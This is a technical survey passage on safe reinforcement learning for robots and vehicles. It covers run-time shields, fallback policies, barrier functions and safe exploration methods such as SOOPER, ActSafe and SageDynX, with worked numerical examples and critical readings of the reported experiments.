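A shield is a run-time component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Much shield research uses a finite set of states and actions instead of differential equations. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes growing interest in learning the underlying model during operation. Gaussian processes can also supply such a model, but the methods here learn or repair a discrete one.

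*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that starts with no model. It builds a finite-state machine from the agent's experience and merges states that seem to behave alike, so one accident can lead the shield to block similar actions elsewhere. It treats an action the agent has never tried as safe, because otherwise the agent could hardly explore. This is the opposite of μlearning's rule. The shield guarantees safety only once the learned machine covers everything the real system can do, and until then the agent learns partly through accidents.

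In a grid world with two robots, dynamic shielding reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car-racing game, it reduced the number by about 77%. Merging can also block useful actions. The final grid-world controllers trained with dynamic shielding were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for those trained without a shield.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) starts from a logical specification that lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must provide. For example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the specification assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the algorithm pauses the agent and weakens the assumption. No controller can then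 meet both requirements, so the algorithm must also weaken a guarantee before it computes a new shield.

This method adds a possibility that the engineers had excluded, whereas μlearning removes ones they had listed. It can therefore handle a surprise that would rule out every possibility on μlearning's list, but the original guarantees may already have failed by then. Georgescu and colleagues report perfect compliance in their tests, but that result means less if the repair has relaxed the agent's requirements.

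Other shields use learned probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their algorithm estimates an interval for each probability and periodically computes a new shield. By default, the shield permits an action if, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits those closest to the safest one.

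Such a cautious shield can keep the agent from collecting the data needed to relax it, so Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random among all actions. In two of their five environments, agents that always obeyed the shield missed better routes. However, these random steps mean that violations can occur throughout training.

The shield did not always make the final policies safer either. On a task of flying around a gravity well, 3.9% of episodes were unsafe with the shield and 99.2% without it, but on an aircraft task, 8.3% were unsafe with it and 7.3% without. The agent in the aircraft task had found an imperfect route early, and the shield kept it on that route because less familiar ones had wider intervals. Updating the shield more often made this worse, with 12.9% of episodes unsafe when it changed every 250 episodes and 7.0% when it changed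 every 2,000. Safety also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. On a task with a choice between two 100-step roads, shields that looked 75 steps ahead or less let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the shield looked 100 steps ahead.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) obtain a stronger guarantee by collecting the data first. With a chosen confidence, the intervals contain all the true probabilities, and every policy the shield permits then keeps the total probability of a violation below a set limit. The shield tracks how much of this limit remains, whereas Brorholt and colleagues' shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. If 10% remains and an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the agent may allot 5% to one state and 15% to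 the other, because these average 10%. When the probabilities are uncertain, the average must stay within 10% even for the worst values in the intervals.

If nobody knows which transitions are possible, the method also needs a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. In the faulty brake example, if a fault would cause at least 1% of stops to fail, about 370 stops without a failure rule it out with 95% confidence. If the minimum is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 37,000 stops.

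In experiments with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action, the robust shields met their safety limits, though with few samples a shield sometimes could not be constructed. Shields based on single best estimates of the probabilities often failed to meet the limits when samples were scarce. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the theorem is better evidence than the tests. The samples came from a simulator, and the method does not include a way to collect them safely on a real system.

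## Turning an uncertain model into safe actions

A shield for a system with finitely many states can permit only actions that are acceptable under the worst probabilities in its intervals. For a robot with continuous states, the model set usually consists of functions, and finding the worst one is much harder. Methods for such systems use tests that require less computation, and the choice of test affects how much more the agent is allowed to do when its model improves.

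### The ideal test and its cost

Let F be the model set. In state s, the ideal test permits an action a if there is a policy π such that taking a and then following π satisfies h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step under every model in F. The same π has to work for all the models because the agent doesn't know which one is true. When an update removes a model from F, π has to work for one fewer model, so every action that passed before still passes, and others may now pass too.

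For the car at 10 m/s and 16 m from the wall, for example, narrowing b from 4–8 to 5–7 m/s² makes coasting for another half second permissible. The worst model is easy to find here because it always has the weakest brakes. For a drone in unknown wind, the worst model might have wind pushing left beside one wall and right beside another. The test then has to search over infinitely many functions, and repeat the search for every candidate policy. Even with known dynamics, finding an exact safe set takes a lot of computation. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai, 2020) cites a case that took three days for a system with four state components, and calls exact computation intractable above five components.

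Predictive controllers avoid this search by planning with tubes, and some exploration methods check only a sample of models. The methods below fix the policy π in advance, compute a smaller safe set that is easier to update, or look only one step ahead.

### SOOPER: a fallback policy and a cost budget

An agent that already has a cautious policy only has to check that this fallback could still take over after the proposed action, rather than search over policies. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses this idea in SOOPER, a method for CMDPs with a cost budget K. The fallback comes from a simulator or old data and must meet the budget under every model in the initial model set.

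The agent would still have to find the model under which the fallback costs the most. SOOPER replaces this search with a prediction from the mean model, plus a penalty wherever that model is uncertain:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( C(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ) ].

The predicted trajectory starts in s with action a and then follows the fallback. C is the cost of a step, σ contains the standard deviation of the model's prediction for each state component, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn Q from simulated trajectories, just as it would learn to predict a reward.

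If λ is large enough, Q is at least as high as the fallback's cost under the worst model in the set. Wendl and colleagues prove this for

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/ω,

where n is the number of state components, β is the multiplier that sets the width of the model set, and ω is the standard deviation of the random noise in the dynamics. C̄ is the highest possible cost of one step, or a bound on the kernel if that is larger. The noise appears because an error in the predicted next state matters only relative to it. If noise scatters the next state over a metre anyway, an error of a centimetre hardly changes the distribution of outcomes. The factor γ/(1 − γ) covers all the later costs that one such error can affect.

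This value of λ is extremely conservative. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 5.7 and ω = 0.1, λ is about 17,000. If ‖σ‖ is only 0.001 at every step, the penalties add about 1,700 to the estimate, although no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. When Wendl and colleagues tuned λ in one of their experiments, lower values gave higher rewards.

At step t, the agent carries out its proposed action only if

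(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < K.

Otherwise the fallback takes over. The safety proof assumes that it then stays in control for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 0.99, and the agent has accumulated a discounted cost of 3 in its first 20 steps. It now proposes a shortcut between two obstacles. The table shows the same decision in an early episode and in a later one, after more data have halved the uncertainty penalty.

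| | Early episode | Later episode |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost so far | 3 | 3 |
| Predicted cost of the short cut followed by the fallback | 5 | 5 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total, with γ²⁰ ≈ 0.82 | 3 + 0.82 × 10 = 11.2 | 3 + 0.82 × 7.5 = 9.1 |
| Decision | Fallback takes over | Agent takes the short cut |

The test does not include the future cost of continuing with the learned policy, because the agent can switch to the fallback at any later step. The agent can therefore enter states that the fallback would avoid, as long as the fallback could get out of them within the remaining budget.

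### What SOOPER guarantees

The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise, known smoothness constants, a known norm bound B, and a model set that contains the true dynamics throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode has an expected discounted cost of at most K.

The proof is by induction. If the first proposed action fails the test, the fallback runs from the start and meets the budget by assumption. If an action passes, the agent could switch to the fallback at the next step and still expect to finish within the budget, and it does so if the next proposal fails.

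This theorem, like Vignola and colleagues', limits expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues list two extensions as open problems: constraints that must hold in particular states with high probability, and learning from one trajectory without resets.

SOOPER trains its policy inside the learned model, without any constraint. Whenever the switching rule would call the fallback, the simulated episode ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid the switch only where it can do better on its own. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs on two tasks because it was trained without any signal of when the fallback would take over.

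A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the agent to collect useful data. With this bonus, the total regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the maximum information gain. The average regret per episode approaches zero if Γ⁷ grows more slowly than N. The result also requires that, from any starting state, the fallback never accumulates more cost than the best permitted policy. Otherwise, SOOPER may converge to a worse policy, the best one from which the fallback can always take over within the budget.

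### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The implementation uses an ensemble of neural networks, so the proof's calibration assumption may not hold. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, after training the fallback on slightly wrong dynamics. They estimated each policy's cost from 128 trajectories and recorded the highest estimate during training. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and it matched or beat every competing method that also did. The cost estimates are averages, like the quantity in the theorem, so they don't show the cost of the worst trajectory.

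SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions ranging from −1 to 1. Such disturbances violate the theorem's noise assumption.

Another test shows that a fallback can speed up learning as well as keep the agent safe. The test halved the target's radius in a navigation task, and SOOPER started from a policy that could already reach the larger target. A competing method started from the same policy but used a simple braking rule as its fallback. It stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that learned their task policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even with the better fallback.

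In a hardware test, SOOPER drove a remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a fallback from a simulator. Over five runs, its average reward rose to roughly twice that of the fallback, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second experiment, the fallback was trained on 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved within the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre is proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have hit tyres gently and still stayed within the budget.

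### Recovery-based shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies a similar test to a limit that must hold at every step. The method needs a simple backup controller and a known region that the system never leaves under that controller. For example, a controller that balances a pole on a cart might have such a region around the upright position.

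Before each action, the algorithm uses a Gaussian process model to predict the states the agent would reach if it took the action and then followed the backup controller for N steps. Each predicted state is a normal distribution, which the algorithm represents by an ellipsoid. The agent takes the action if every ellipsoid lies within the constraint set and the last one lies inside the known region. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The algorithm repeats the test at the next step, so the learned policy can regain control.

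Simulating random trajectories could replace these ellipsoids, but it is slow when the permitted risk is small. Certifying a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 samples per decision, according to a formula that Goodall cites. The ellipsoids avoid this sampling but rely on an approximation. A normal distribution generally does not stay normal under nonlinear dynamics, and the safety theorem assumes that the difference is negligible. Even at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the theorem guarantees only a 90% probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps.

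At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every simulated test on all ten tasks. Among the methods that were always safe, it had the highest reward or tied for it on seven tasks, although two competitors knew the exact dynamics. However, the agent committed some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated. Its perfect safety score at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of safety during learning, when the shield matters most.

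The shield could also be very restrictive. When a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shielded agent's average reward was 31, compared with 152 for CPO, which was safe 98% of the time. On a hopping robot with 11 state components, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot earned the full bonus for staying upright and nothing for moving forward.

### A region of attraction that grows with data

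An agent can certify a whole region of states, rather than testing one action at a time, and enlarge that region as its model improves. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) does this with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, somewhat like the energy of a pendulum. If every step reduces v throughout the region where v(s) ≤ c, a system that starts there never leaves and settles at the resting point, so the region is part of the policy's region of attraction. The region is also safe if it contains no forbidden states.

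With an uncertain model, v must fall even for the worst next state in the predicted range. Suppose s is a single number, v(s) = |s|, and the model predicts that the policy will halve s at each step. If this prediction can be off by up to 0.2s², the next state may be as large as 0.5|s| + 0.2s² in magnitude, which is smaller than |s| only when 0 < |s| < 2.5. If more data halve the possible error to 0.1s², the limit rises to 5, so the certified region doubles in width without any change to the policy.

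A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid of points and requires a slightly larger decrease at each one to account for the states between them. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state components. At 100 points per component, a pendulum with an angle and a speed needs 10,000 points, and a robot with six components needs a trillion.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the method to improve a neural-network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum. The certified region grew as the agent collected data, and the pendulum never fell over. Besides a smooth system, the method requires a Lyapunov function that someone must supply, as Shih and colleagues point out, and it relies on resetting the system at every time step, as Wendl and colleagues note.

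### Checking the current state by simulation

Shih and colleagues avoid the grid by checking only the state the robot is in. They assume the equations of motion are known except for a few constants, such as the mass of an object in the robot's grip. Before deployment, they use reinforcement learning to train a safety policy that takes these constants as inputs and aims to keep the robot as far as possible from obstacles. During operation, the robot estimates the constants from its movements and keeps a set P of plausible values.

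At each step, the robot simulates the safety policy from its current state for every value in P and records the closest approach to an obstacle:

V(s) = min over p in P, and over t = 0, …, T, of l(sₜ),

where l is the distance to the forbidden region (negative inside it) and T is the length of the simulation. If V(s) is at least a chosen margin, the robot may take any action. Otherwise the safety policy acts. As P shrinks, the minimum runs over fewer values, so the robot tends to get more freedom.

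In one simulation, a vehicle had to steer around an obstacle to a goal. Its true speed was 2.0 m/s, and it started with an estimate of 1.8 m/s and a plausible range from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s. A controller that used only the estimate turned too late and hit the obstacle. One that always allowed for the whole range turned so early that it missed the goal. A third controller, which narrowed the range as it drove, avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

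Shih and colleagues prove that V(s) never overestimates how safe the robot is over the next T steps, provided that P is a finite list containing the true constants. For a continuous range, they use closely spaced values, which loses the guarantee. The test applies to the current state rather than the state after the next action, so the margin has to be large enough to keep the robot safe through one arbitrary action.

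The experiments included 200 simulated trials for each of several robots. The table gives the share of trials without a collision when the robot started in a difficult position and uncertainty about the constants was at its larger setting.

| Robot | Fixed estimate of the constants | Updated set of constants |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 85% | 99.5% |
| Arm with three links | 27.5% | 39.5% |
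| Arm with three links and friction-like damping | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 85% | 95% |

The two methods performed about equally well from random starting positions, where the robot was rarely in danger. Updating helped in every difficult case, but the three-link arm still collided in about 60% of trials. Shih and colleagues say the result was better with damping because a good safety policy is then easier to learn. This suggests that the learned policy, rather than the uncertain mass, caused many of the remaining collisions.

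In another experiment, the researchers added the safety test to a model-based reinforcement learner that planned its own movements. Over 100 runs with a two-link arm, the collision rate was 4% with the test and 21% without it. The arm also reached its goal in 93% of runs with the test, compared with 77% without it.

### Barrier functions and the next step

A control barrier function replaces the prediction of a whole trajectory with a condition on the next step. Let ψ(s) be a function that is positive inside the region where the system should stay and zero on its boundary. In discrete time, every action must satisfy

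ψ(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) ψ(sₜ), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

The safety margin ψ can shrink by at most a fraction α per step, so it never becomes negative. This works only if some available action always keeps ψ within that limit. For a car approaching a wall at distance d, ψ = d fails because a fast car near the wall can't stop d from shrinking too quickly. But ψ = d − v²/(2b) works, where v is the car's speed and b is its maximum braking deceleration, because full braking keeps ψ from falling.

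Suppose the car is again moving at 10 m/s, 16 m from the wall, with b at least 5 m/s². It needs at most 10 m to stop, so its margin is 6 m, and coasting for half a second would reduce this to 1 m. With α = 0.9, the margin must stay above 0.6 m, so the car may coast. With α = 0.5, it must stay above 3 m, so the car has to slow down, even though coasting would be safe. A smaller α makes the controller intervene earlier and more gently.

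If the model is uncertain, the inequality has to hold for every next state in the predicted range. Suppose a robot is moving at 8 m/s under a speed limit of 10 m/s, so ψ = 10 − 8 = 2. With α = 0.5, its next speed may be at most 9 m/s. If predictions can be off by 0.6 m/s, the robot must choose an action with a predicted speed of at most 8.4 m/s. With a better model, whose error is at most 0.2 m/s, it could choose one with a predicted speed of up to 8.8 m/s.

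The calculation is fast if the model is control-affine, meaning the predicted change in state depends linearly on the action. If ψ is also linear, as it is for a speed limit, the inequality becomes a linear constraint on the action. The controller can then solve a small quadratic program to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

### Barrier methods that don't relax with data

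In principle, the uncertainty margin shrinks as the agent learns. In two recent methods it does not, for different reasons.

Cohen and Belta (2023), in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, study systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change and u the action. The agent knows g, which describes the effect of its actions, and learns the drift f, which describes how the system moves on its own. To the learned policy k they add a safeguarding term:

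u = k(x) − c · g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ.

Here c is a positive constant, and B is a barrier function that grows without bound near the boundary of the permitted region. The added term pushes the system in the direction that decreases B. Close enough to the boundary, this push outweighs any finite drift, so the safety proof does not depend on an estimate of f. Learning f improves the policy's performance but does not change the safety limit.

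In a simulation with two state components, the learned policy left the permitted region several times without the safeguarding term but stayed inside with it. A third version replaced the term by including the barrier in the cost that the policy was learning to minimize, and it broke the constraint at first and respected it only later. Cohen and Belta's method makes safety independent of how well the agent learns, but it assumes that the action can be as strong as necessary. They warn that the term may exceed what real actuators can deliver. For example, it could require a car to brake at 20 m/s² when its brakes can reach only 6 m/s².

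*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) does use an uncertainty margin. It trains an ensemble of control-affine neural networks on a million recorded transitions, then keeps the model fixed while the agent learns its task, partly because earlier work had found such models unstable when trained during operation. The margin therefore doesn't shrink with new experience. The method also leaves open how to collect the million transitions safely.

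CAPSULE calculates the margin by averaging the networks' estimates of how noisy the next state is. The margin leaves out disagreement between the networks, which is the usual sign that an ensemble lacks data. If the networks predicted very different outcomes in an unfamiliar situation, each with little noise, the margin would be small. The published formula also subtracts the margin from every component of the predicted state. This is cautious for a lower limit, but the controller would have to add the margin for an upper speed limit.

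If no action satisfies the inequality, CAPSULE allows a violation at a high penalty so that the controller can always act. Narava and colleagues tested it on three simulated walking and running robots with speed limits. CAPSULE had fewer violations than three CMDP algorithms, though still some, and earned comparable rewards. It also had an advantage because it used the recorded transitions, which the other algorithms don't use.

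### Comparing the methods

| Method | What someone must supply | Computation | Effect of new data on the safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A fallback that meets the budget under every initial model | Retraining between episodes, then one evaluation of Q per decision | The penalty shrinks, so the fallback takes over less often |
| Recovery-based shielding | A backup controller and a region where it is safe | A prediction of up to N steps per decision | The ellipsoids shrink, so more actions pass |
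| Growing region of attraction | A Lyapunov function and a safe initial policy | A check of the whole grid after each update | The certified region grows |
| Online reachability updates | Equations with a few unknown constants | One simulation per plausible value at each decision | The robot has fewer values to allow for |
| Cohen and Belta's safeguarding term | A barrier function, the effect of actions, and strong actuators | One formula | None |
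| CAPSULE | A barrier function and recorded data | A small optimization per decision | None after the initial training |

A method can be too slow to use on fast hardware. The race car has about 0.017 seconds for each decision, whereas Shih and colleagues' safety check took about 0.06 seconds for the simulated vehicle and between 0.10 and 0.25 seconds for the arms and the quadrotor. A learned function such as Q is fast enough, but the agent then depends on its accuracy. Barrier functions are also fast, because a valid ψ already accounts for everything that could happen after the next step, but designing such a ψ is hard.

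A fallback and a recomputed safe set differ less than the table suggests. Shih and colleagues' safe set consists of the states from which one particular policy avoids obstacles, so their test is also only as permissive as that policy. More data can't remove the caution that comes from the policy. Suppose the car's maximum braking is known to be exactly 6 m/s², but its fallback uses only half of that. At 10 m/s the car could stop in 8.3 m, yet the test would make it hand over control at least 16.7 m from the wall. To use the remaining distance, the car needs a better fallback that has also been shown to be safe.

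## Choosing informative actions without leaving the safe set

New data can justify relaxing a safety limit only if they come from situations relevant to that limit. An agent that obeys its safety rule and otherwise pursues its reward may never collect such data.

Suppose a delivery car earns 10 for each trip along a dry main road. A shortcut over a bridge would earn 15, but the bridge may be icy, so the car cannot certify that it could stop there. A side road has the same surface as the bridge and plenty of room to stop. A trip along it is safe and would show how slippery the surface is, but it earns only 4. A car that always takes the best certified trip stays on the main road forever. It learns more and more precisely how dry asphalt behaves, but it learns nothing about the bridge's surface and so can never certify the shortcut. One trip along the side road would cost 6 in lost earnings,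 which the car would recover in two trips over the bridge if the bridge turned out to be safe.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, agents often explore through optimism, assuming the best about uncertain options and therefore trying them. Optimism doesn't help the car, because the side road earns only 4 even on the best assumptions, and the pessimistic safety rule excludes the bridge whatever it might earn. SOOPER gives the car another reason to take the side road by adding a bonus for uncertain states to the reward. The three algorithms below use different rules, and each comes with a limit on how much data the agent needs.

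### ActSafe: explore first, then exploit

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, divide learning into two phases. In the first, the agent ignores its task. For each episode it chooses, from the policies it has certified as safe, the one that maximizes

E[ Σₜ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ ],

which is the model's total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory. The prediction uses whichever model in the model set makes this total largest. ActSafe is therefore optimistic about what it can learn and pessimistic about safety. After a fixed number of episodes, the second phase begins and the agent maximizes its reward among the certified policies.

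The first phase would send the delivery car down the side road and every other certified road with an unfamiliar surface, including those that lead nowhere useful.

Exploration enlarges the certified set because of how ActSafe admits new policies. Let P(π′) be the expected cost of a certified policy π′ under the worst model in the model set, and let D(π, π′) be a bound on how much more another policy π could cost, given how much their actions differ. The new policy π joins the certified set if

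P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ K,

where K is the cost budget. Suppose K is 10 and P(π′) is 9. Only policies with D of at most 1 can join. If new data about π′ lower its worst-case cost to 7, policies with D of up to 3 can join as well. The agent thus learns about policies it has never run by reducing its uncertainty about the ones it may run.

The theorem makes the usual assumptions of a known norm bound, Gaussian noise, Lipschitz dynamics and a safe starting policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode then has an expected cost within the budget. After n* episodes, the agent also has a policy whose reward is within ε of the best policy reachable in H rounds of expansion. Here n* is the smallest number for which

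n*/(γβ⁴) ≥ c · (H + 1) · T⁶/ε²,

where T is the length of an episode, γ is the maximum information gain, β is the multiplier that sets the width of the model set, and c collects the remaining constants. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large, and doubling the length of an episode makes it 64 times as large. The bound shows that learning ends, but it is too loose to plan an experiment with.

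With Gaussian processes, ActSafe learned useful models of a simulated pendulum and of a pole on a cart within ten episodes of exploration. It incurred no safety cost in either task. A version that relied on the mean model was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without safety limits. Both earned more reward afterwards than ActSafe, whose caution reduced its reward.

Safety limits can also speed up exploration. In a harder cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OPAX took longer because it spread its exploration over a larger region, much of which a safe policy never visits.

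They also built a version that learns from camera images. Its first 200,000 steps (4% of the total) have no safety requirement, because a network with random weights cannot predict which actions are safe. After this warm-up, it violated the constraints far less than three competing methods on simulated navigation tasks, though it obtained slightly less reward than one of them. When the researchers made the rewards sparse, it clearly outperformed a greedy version that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the cost limit only once. These results are good evidence that directed exploration matters, but weaker evidence about safety during learning, because the comparison excludes the warm-up, when the agent had learned least.

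### Why either outcome of a plan is informative

ActSafe returns the agent to a starting state after each episode. Prajapat and colleagues remove this requirement. They also address the problem that an agent with uncertain dynamics can't steer exactly to the state it plans to measure, which resets don't solve.

The method uses two sets of policies. A policy is in the pessimistic set if, for every model in the model set and every possible noise sequence, it satisfies the constraints over the whole planning horizon and ends in a known safe set. A policy is in the optimistic set if it does this with margin ε under at least one model. If the true dynamics are in the model set, every pessimistic policy is safe, and the optimistic set includes every policy that is safe with margin ε under the true dynamics. Collecting data brings the two sets closer together.

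The agent runs only pessimistic policies. Among these, it looks for one that would reach an uncertain state under at least one model in the set. Even if that model's prediction is wrong, the agent learns something.

Suppose a drone plans a ten-step flight to a windy corner, and one model in its set predicts that it will get there. If every step differed from the prediction by at most 0.1 m, and these errors added up, the drone would end within 1 m of its target. If it ends that close, it has measured the wind near the corner, where its model was uncertain. If it ends farther away, at least one step differed by more than 0.1 m. Apart from noise, this can happen only where the model set allowed a wide range of outcomes, and the drone has now recorded what happens there.

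In general, errors can grow along the trajectory. Let w(s, a) be the full width of the range that the model set allows for the next state. For a measurement to be sure of meeting an uncertainty of at least ε_c, the plan has to aim for a state–action pair where w is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w(ε_c + η) · Σₖ (L + L_w)ᵏ,

with k running from 0 to one less than the horizon. The noise is at most η, L limits how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate, and L_w limits how quickly w changes from place to place.

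This requirement can be hard to meet. With L = 1, L_w = 0.2 and a horizon of 31 steps, ε_d is about 285ε_c + 284η, so noise of η = 0.001 keeps ε_d above 0.28 however much data the agent collects. The theorem lets the user choose any final tolerance ε above a minimum proportional to the noise, but in an unstable system with a long horizon, that minimum may be too high for the guarantee to be useful.

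### Exploring only as far as the reward requires

When no pessimistic policy leads to a sufficiently uncertain state, exploration is complete. Prajapat and colleagues prove that this happens after at most n plans, where n is the largest number with

n/(β²γ) ≤ 8H / (ε_c² ln(1 + H/λ)).

H is now the planning horizon and λ is the noise variance. For common kernels, β²γ grows more slowly than n, so the limit is finite. By then, every policy that is truly safe with margin ε and connected to the starting policies has an equivalent in the pessimistic set. The equivalent may need a few extra steps at the start to move the agent to the right place within its safe set.

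Complete exploration is usually unnecessary. The delivery car does not need to explore a side street whose best possible trip earns 8 when it already has a trip that earns 10. Before each new plan, SageDynX, the full algorithm, therefore compares the highest reward that any optimistic policy could earn under any model in the set with the highest reward that a pessimistic policy is guaranteed to earn. If the two differ by no more than a fixed multiple of ε, the agent stops exploring and uses the pessimistic policy.

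For the car, the possible reward starts at 15 and the guaranteed reward at 10, so it keeps exploring. Exploration ends if the car learns from the side road either that the surface has good grip, which raises the guaranteed reward to 15, or that the bridge would be unsafe under every remaining model, which lowers the possible reward to 10.

If the gap is still too large, the agent picks a pessimistic policy that passes through uncertain states, preferably ones near the optimistic plan. It follows this policy until it has taken an informative measurement, then updates its model and plans again from its current state.

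Whenever its safety guarantee holds, SageDynX also stops exploring within the same limit of n plans and ends with a policy whose reward is close to that of the best connected policy. This reward guarantee covers only the planning horizon. The proof also assumes that the agent can already steer between any two states in the safe set and knows the dynamics there to within ε_c, so it does not apply to an agent parked in an unfamiliar place.

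### A lower limit on the data needed

Prajapat and colleagues also ask how much better another algorithm could do. For the squared exponential kernel, they prove that any algorithm with a comparable reward guarantee needs a number of samples of order

(λ/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(d/2),

where d is the number of state components and B is the norm bound. Their own algorithm needs at most about (1/ε²) · (ln(1/ε))^(2d). Both contain the factor 1/ε², so no method can avoid collecting four times as much data to halve the error.

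The logarithm is raised to different powers in the lower and upper limits on the data needed. With four state components, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the logarithmic factor is about 21 in the lower limit and about 200,000 in the upper one. Prajapat and colleagues describe their exploration strategy as close to optimal for some kernels. That is fair for very small ε, but at ε = 0.01 the two limits don't rule out a method that needs several thousand times less data. The gap is wider for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions.

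The proof of the lower bound uses a special case in which the next state depends only on the action and the constraints are too loose to restrict the agent. The agent then faces a bandit problem, for which other researchers had already proved a lower bound. This shows that learning the dynamics takes a lot of data even without danger. How much more data the agent needs to stay safe remains unknown.

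### The drone and the racing car

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in two simulations. A drone with six state components had to follow a heart-shaped path in wind, and a car with four state components had to follow an elliptical track. The researchers compared SageDynX with a controller that never updated its model and with one that explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task. Over ten runs, SageDynX accumulated about a tenth as much regret as either, with regret based on the distance from where a controller with exact knowledge would have been. It strayed from the path at first to collect data and then followed it closely. The researchers observed no constraint violations.

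Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, roughly half the time between its decisions. It was this fast because the program checked each plan against 15 models drawn at random from the model set, rather than against every model. In theory, the controller can rely on sampling only if it also tightens the constraints to allow for the models it has missed. The researchers left out this tightening in the experiments and instead adjusted the number of samples until the predictions covered the possible outcomes well enough.

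The learning problem was also fairly easy. The drone's model had 21 fixed features with unknown weights and the car's had nine, so a modest amount of data could determine the weights. The tests therefore support the exploration rule better than they support the safety theorem.

### Checking a constraint on sampled models

Vignola and colleagues make sampling part of the theory, though for expected cost and with resets. Before learning starts, their algorithm draws M complete dynamics models f¹, …, f^M at random from the Gaussian process prior. In each episode it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies

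J(π, fᵐ) ≤ K − Δ for every m from 1 to M,

where J is the expected cost of the policy under a given model and Δ is a safety margin.

The argument resembles the one for Fulton and Platzer's list of verified models, except that no model on the list has to be exactly right. Suppose that one of the M models predicts every component of the next state to within ζ of the truth, for every state and action. The policy's real expected cost then exceeds its cost under that model by at most

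Δ = ζ√d · T²C̄/ω,

where C̄ is the highest cost of one step and ω is the standard deviation of the noise. Since the policy costs at most K − Δ under all the sampled models, its real cost is at most K.

After each episode, the algorithm adjusts the sampled models to fit the new confidence ranges. If a model predicts a deceleration of 7 m/s² at some spot and the data narrow the range there to 5.8–6.2 m/s², the algorithm changes the 7 to 6.2. As long as the truth lies inside the range, this can only move a model closer to the truth, so the model that was already close stays close. The safety proof would hold even if the samples never changed, but the updates remove needlessly bad predictions, which lets the agent do more.

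### How many models are enough

If a random model is close enough with probability p, the chance that all M miss is (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep this below δ, the algorithm needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For example, if one model in 100 is close enough, 299 models give 95% confidence that at least one is, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A confidence of 99% takes 459. Extra confidence is cheap, and the difficulty lies in p. Vignola and colleagues use the bound

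p ≥ exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where φ(ζ) grows as the required closeness ζ shrinks. The norm bound appears squared in the exponent. For a single state component and the norm of 10 that Fiedler and colleagues used in their tests, the bound on p is below e⁻⁵⁰, and the formula asks for more than 10²² models.

The closeness requirement makes matters worse because the margin Δ has to be smaller than the amount by which the known starting policy stays under budget. If that amount is 1, an episode has 100 steps, the state has four components, C̄ is 1 and ω is 0.1, then ζ must be below 0.000005, and a random function almost never stays that close to another everywhere.

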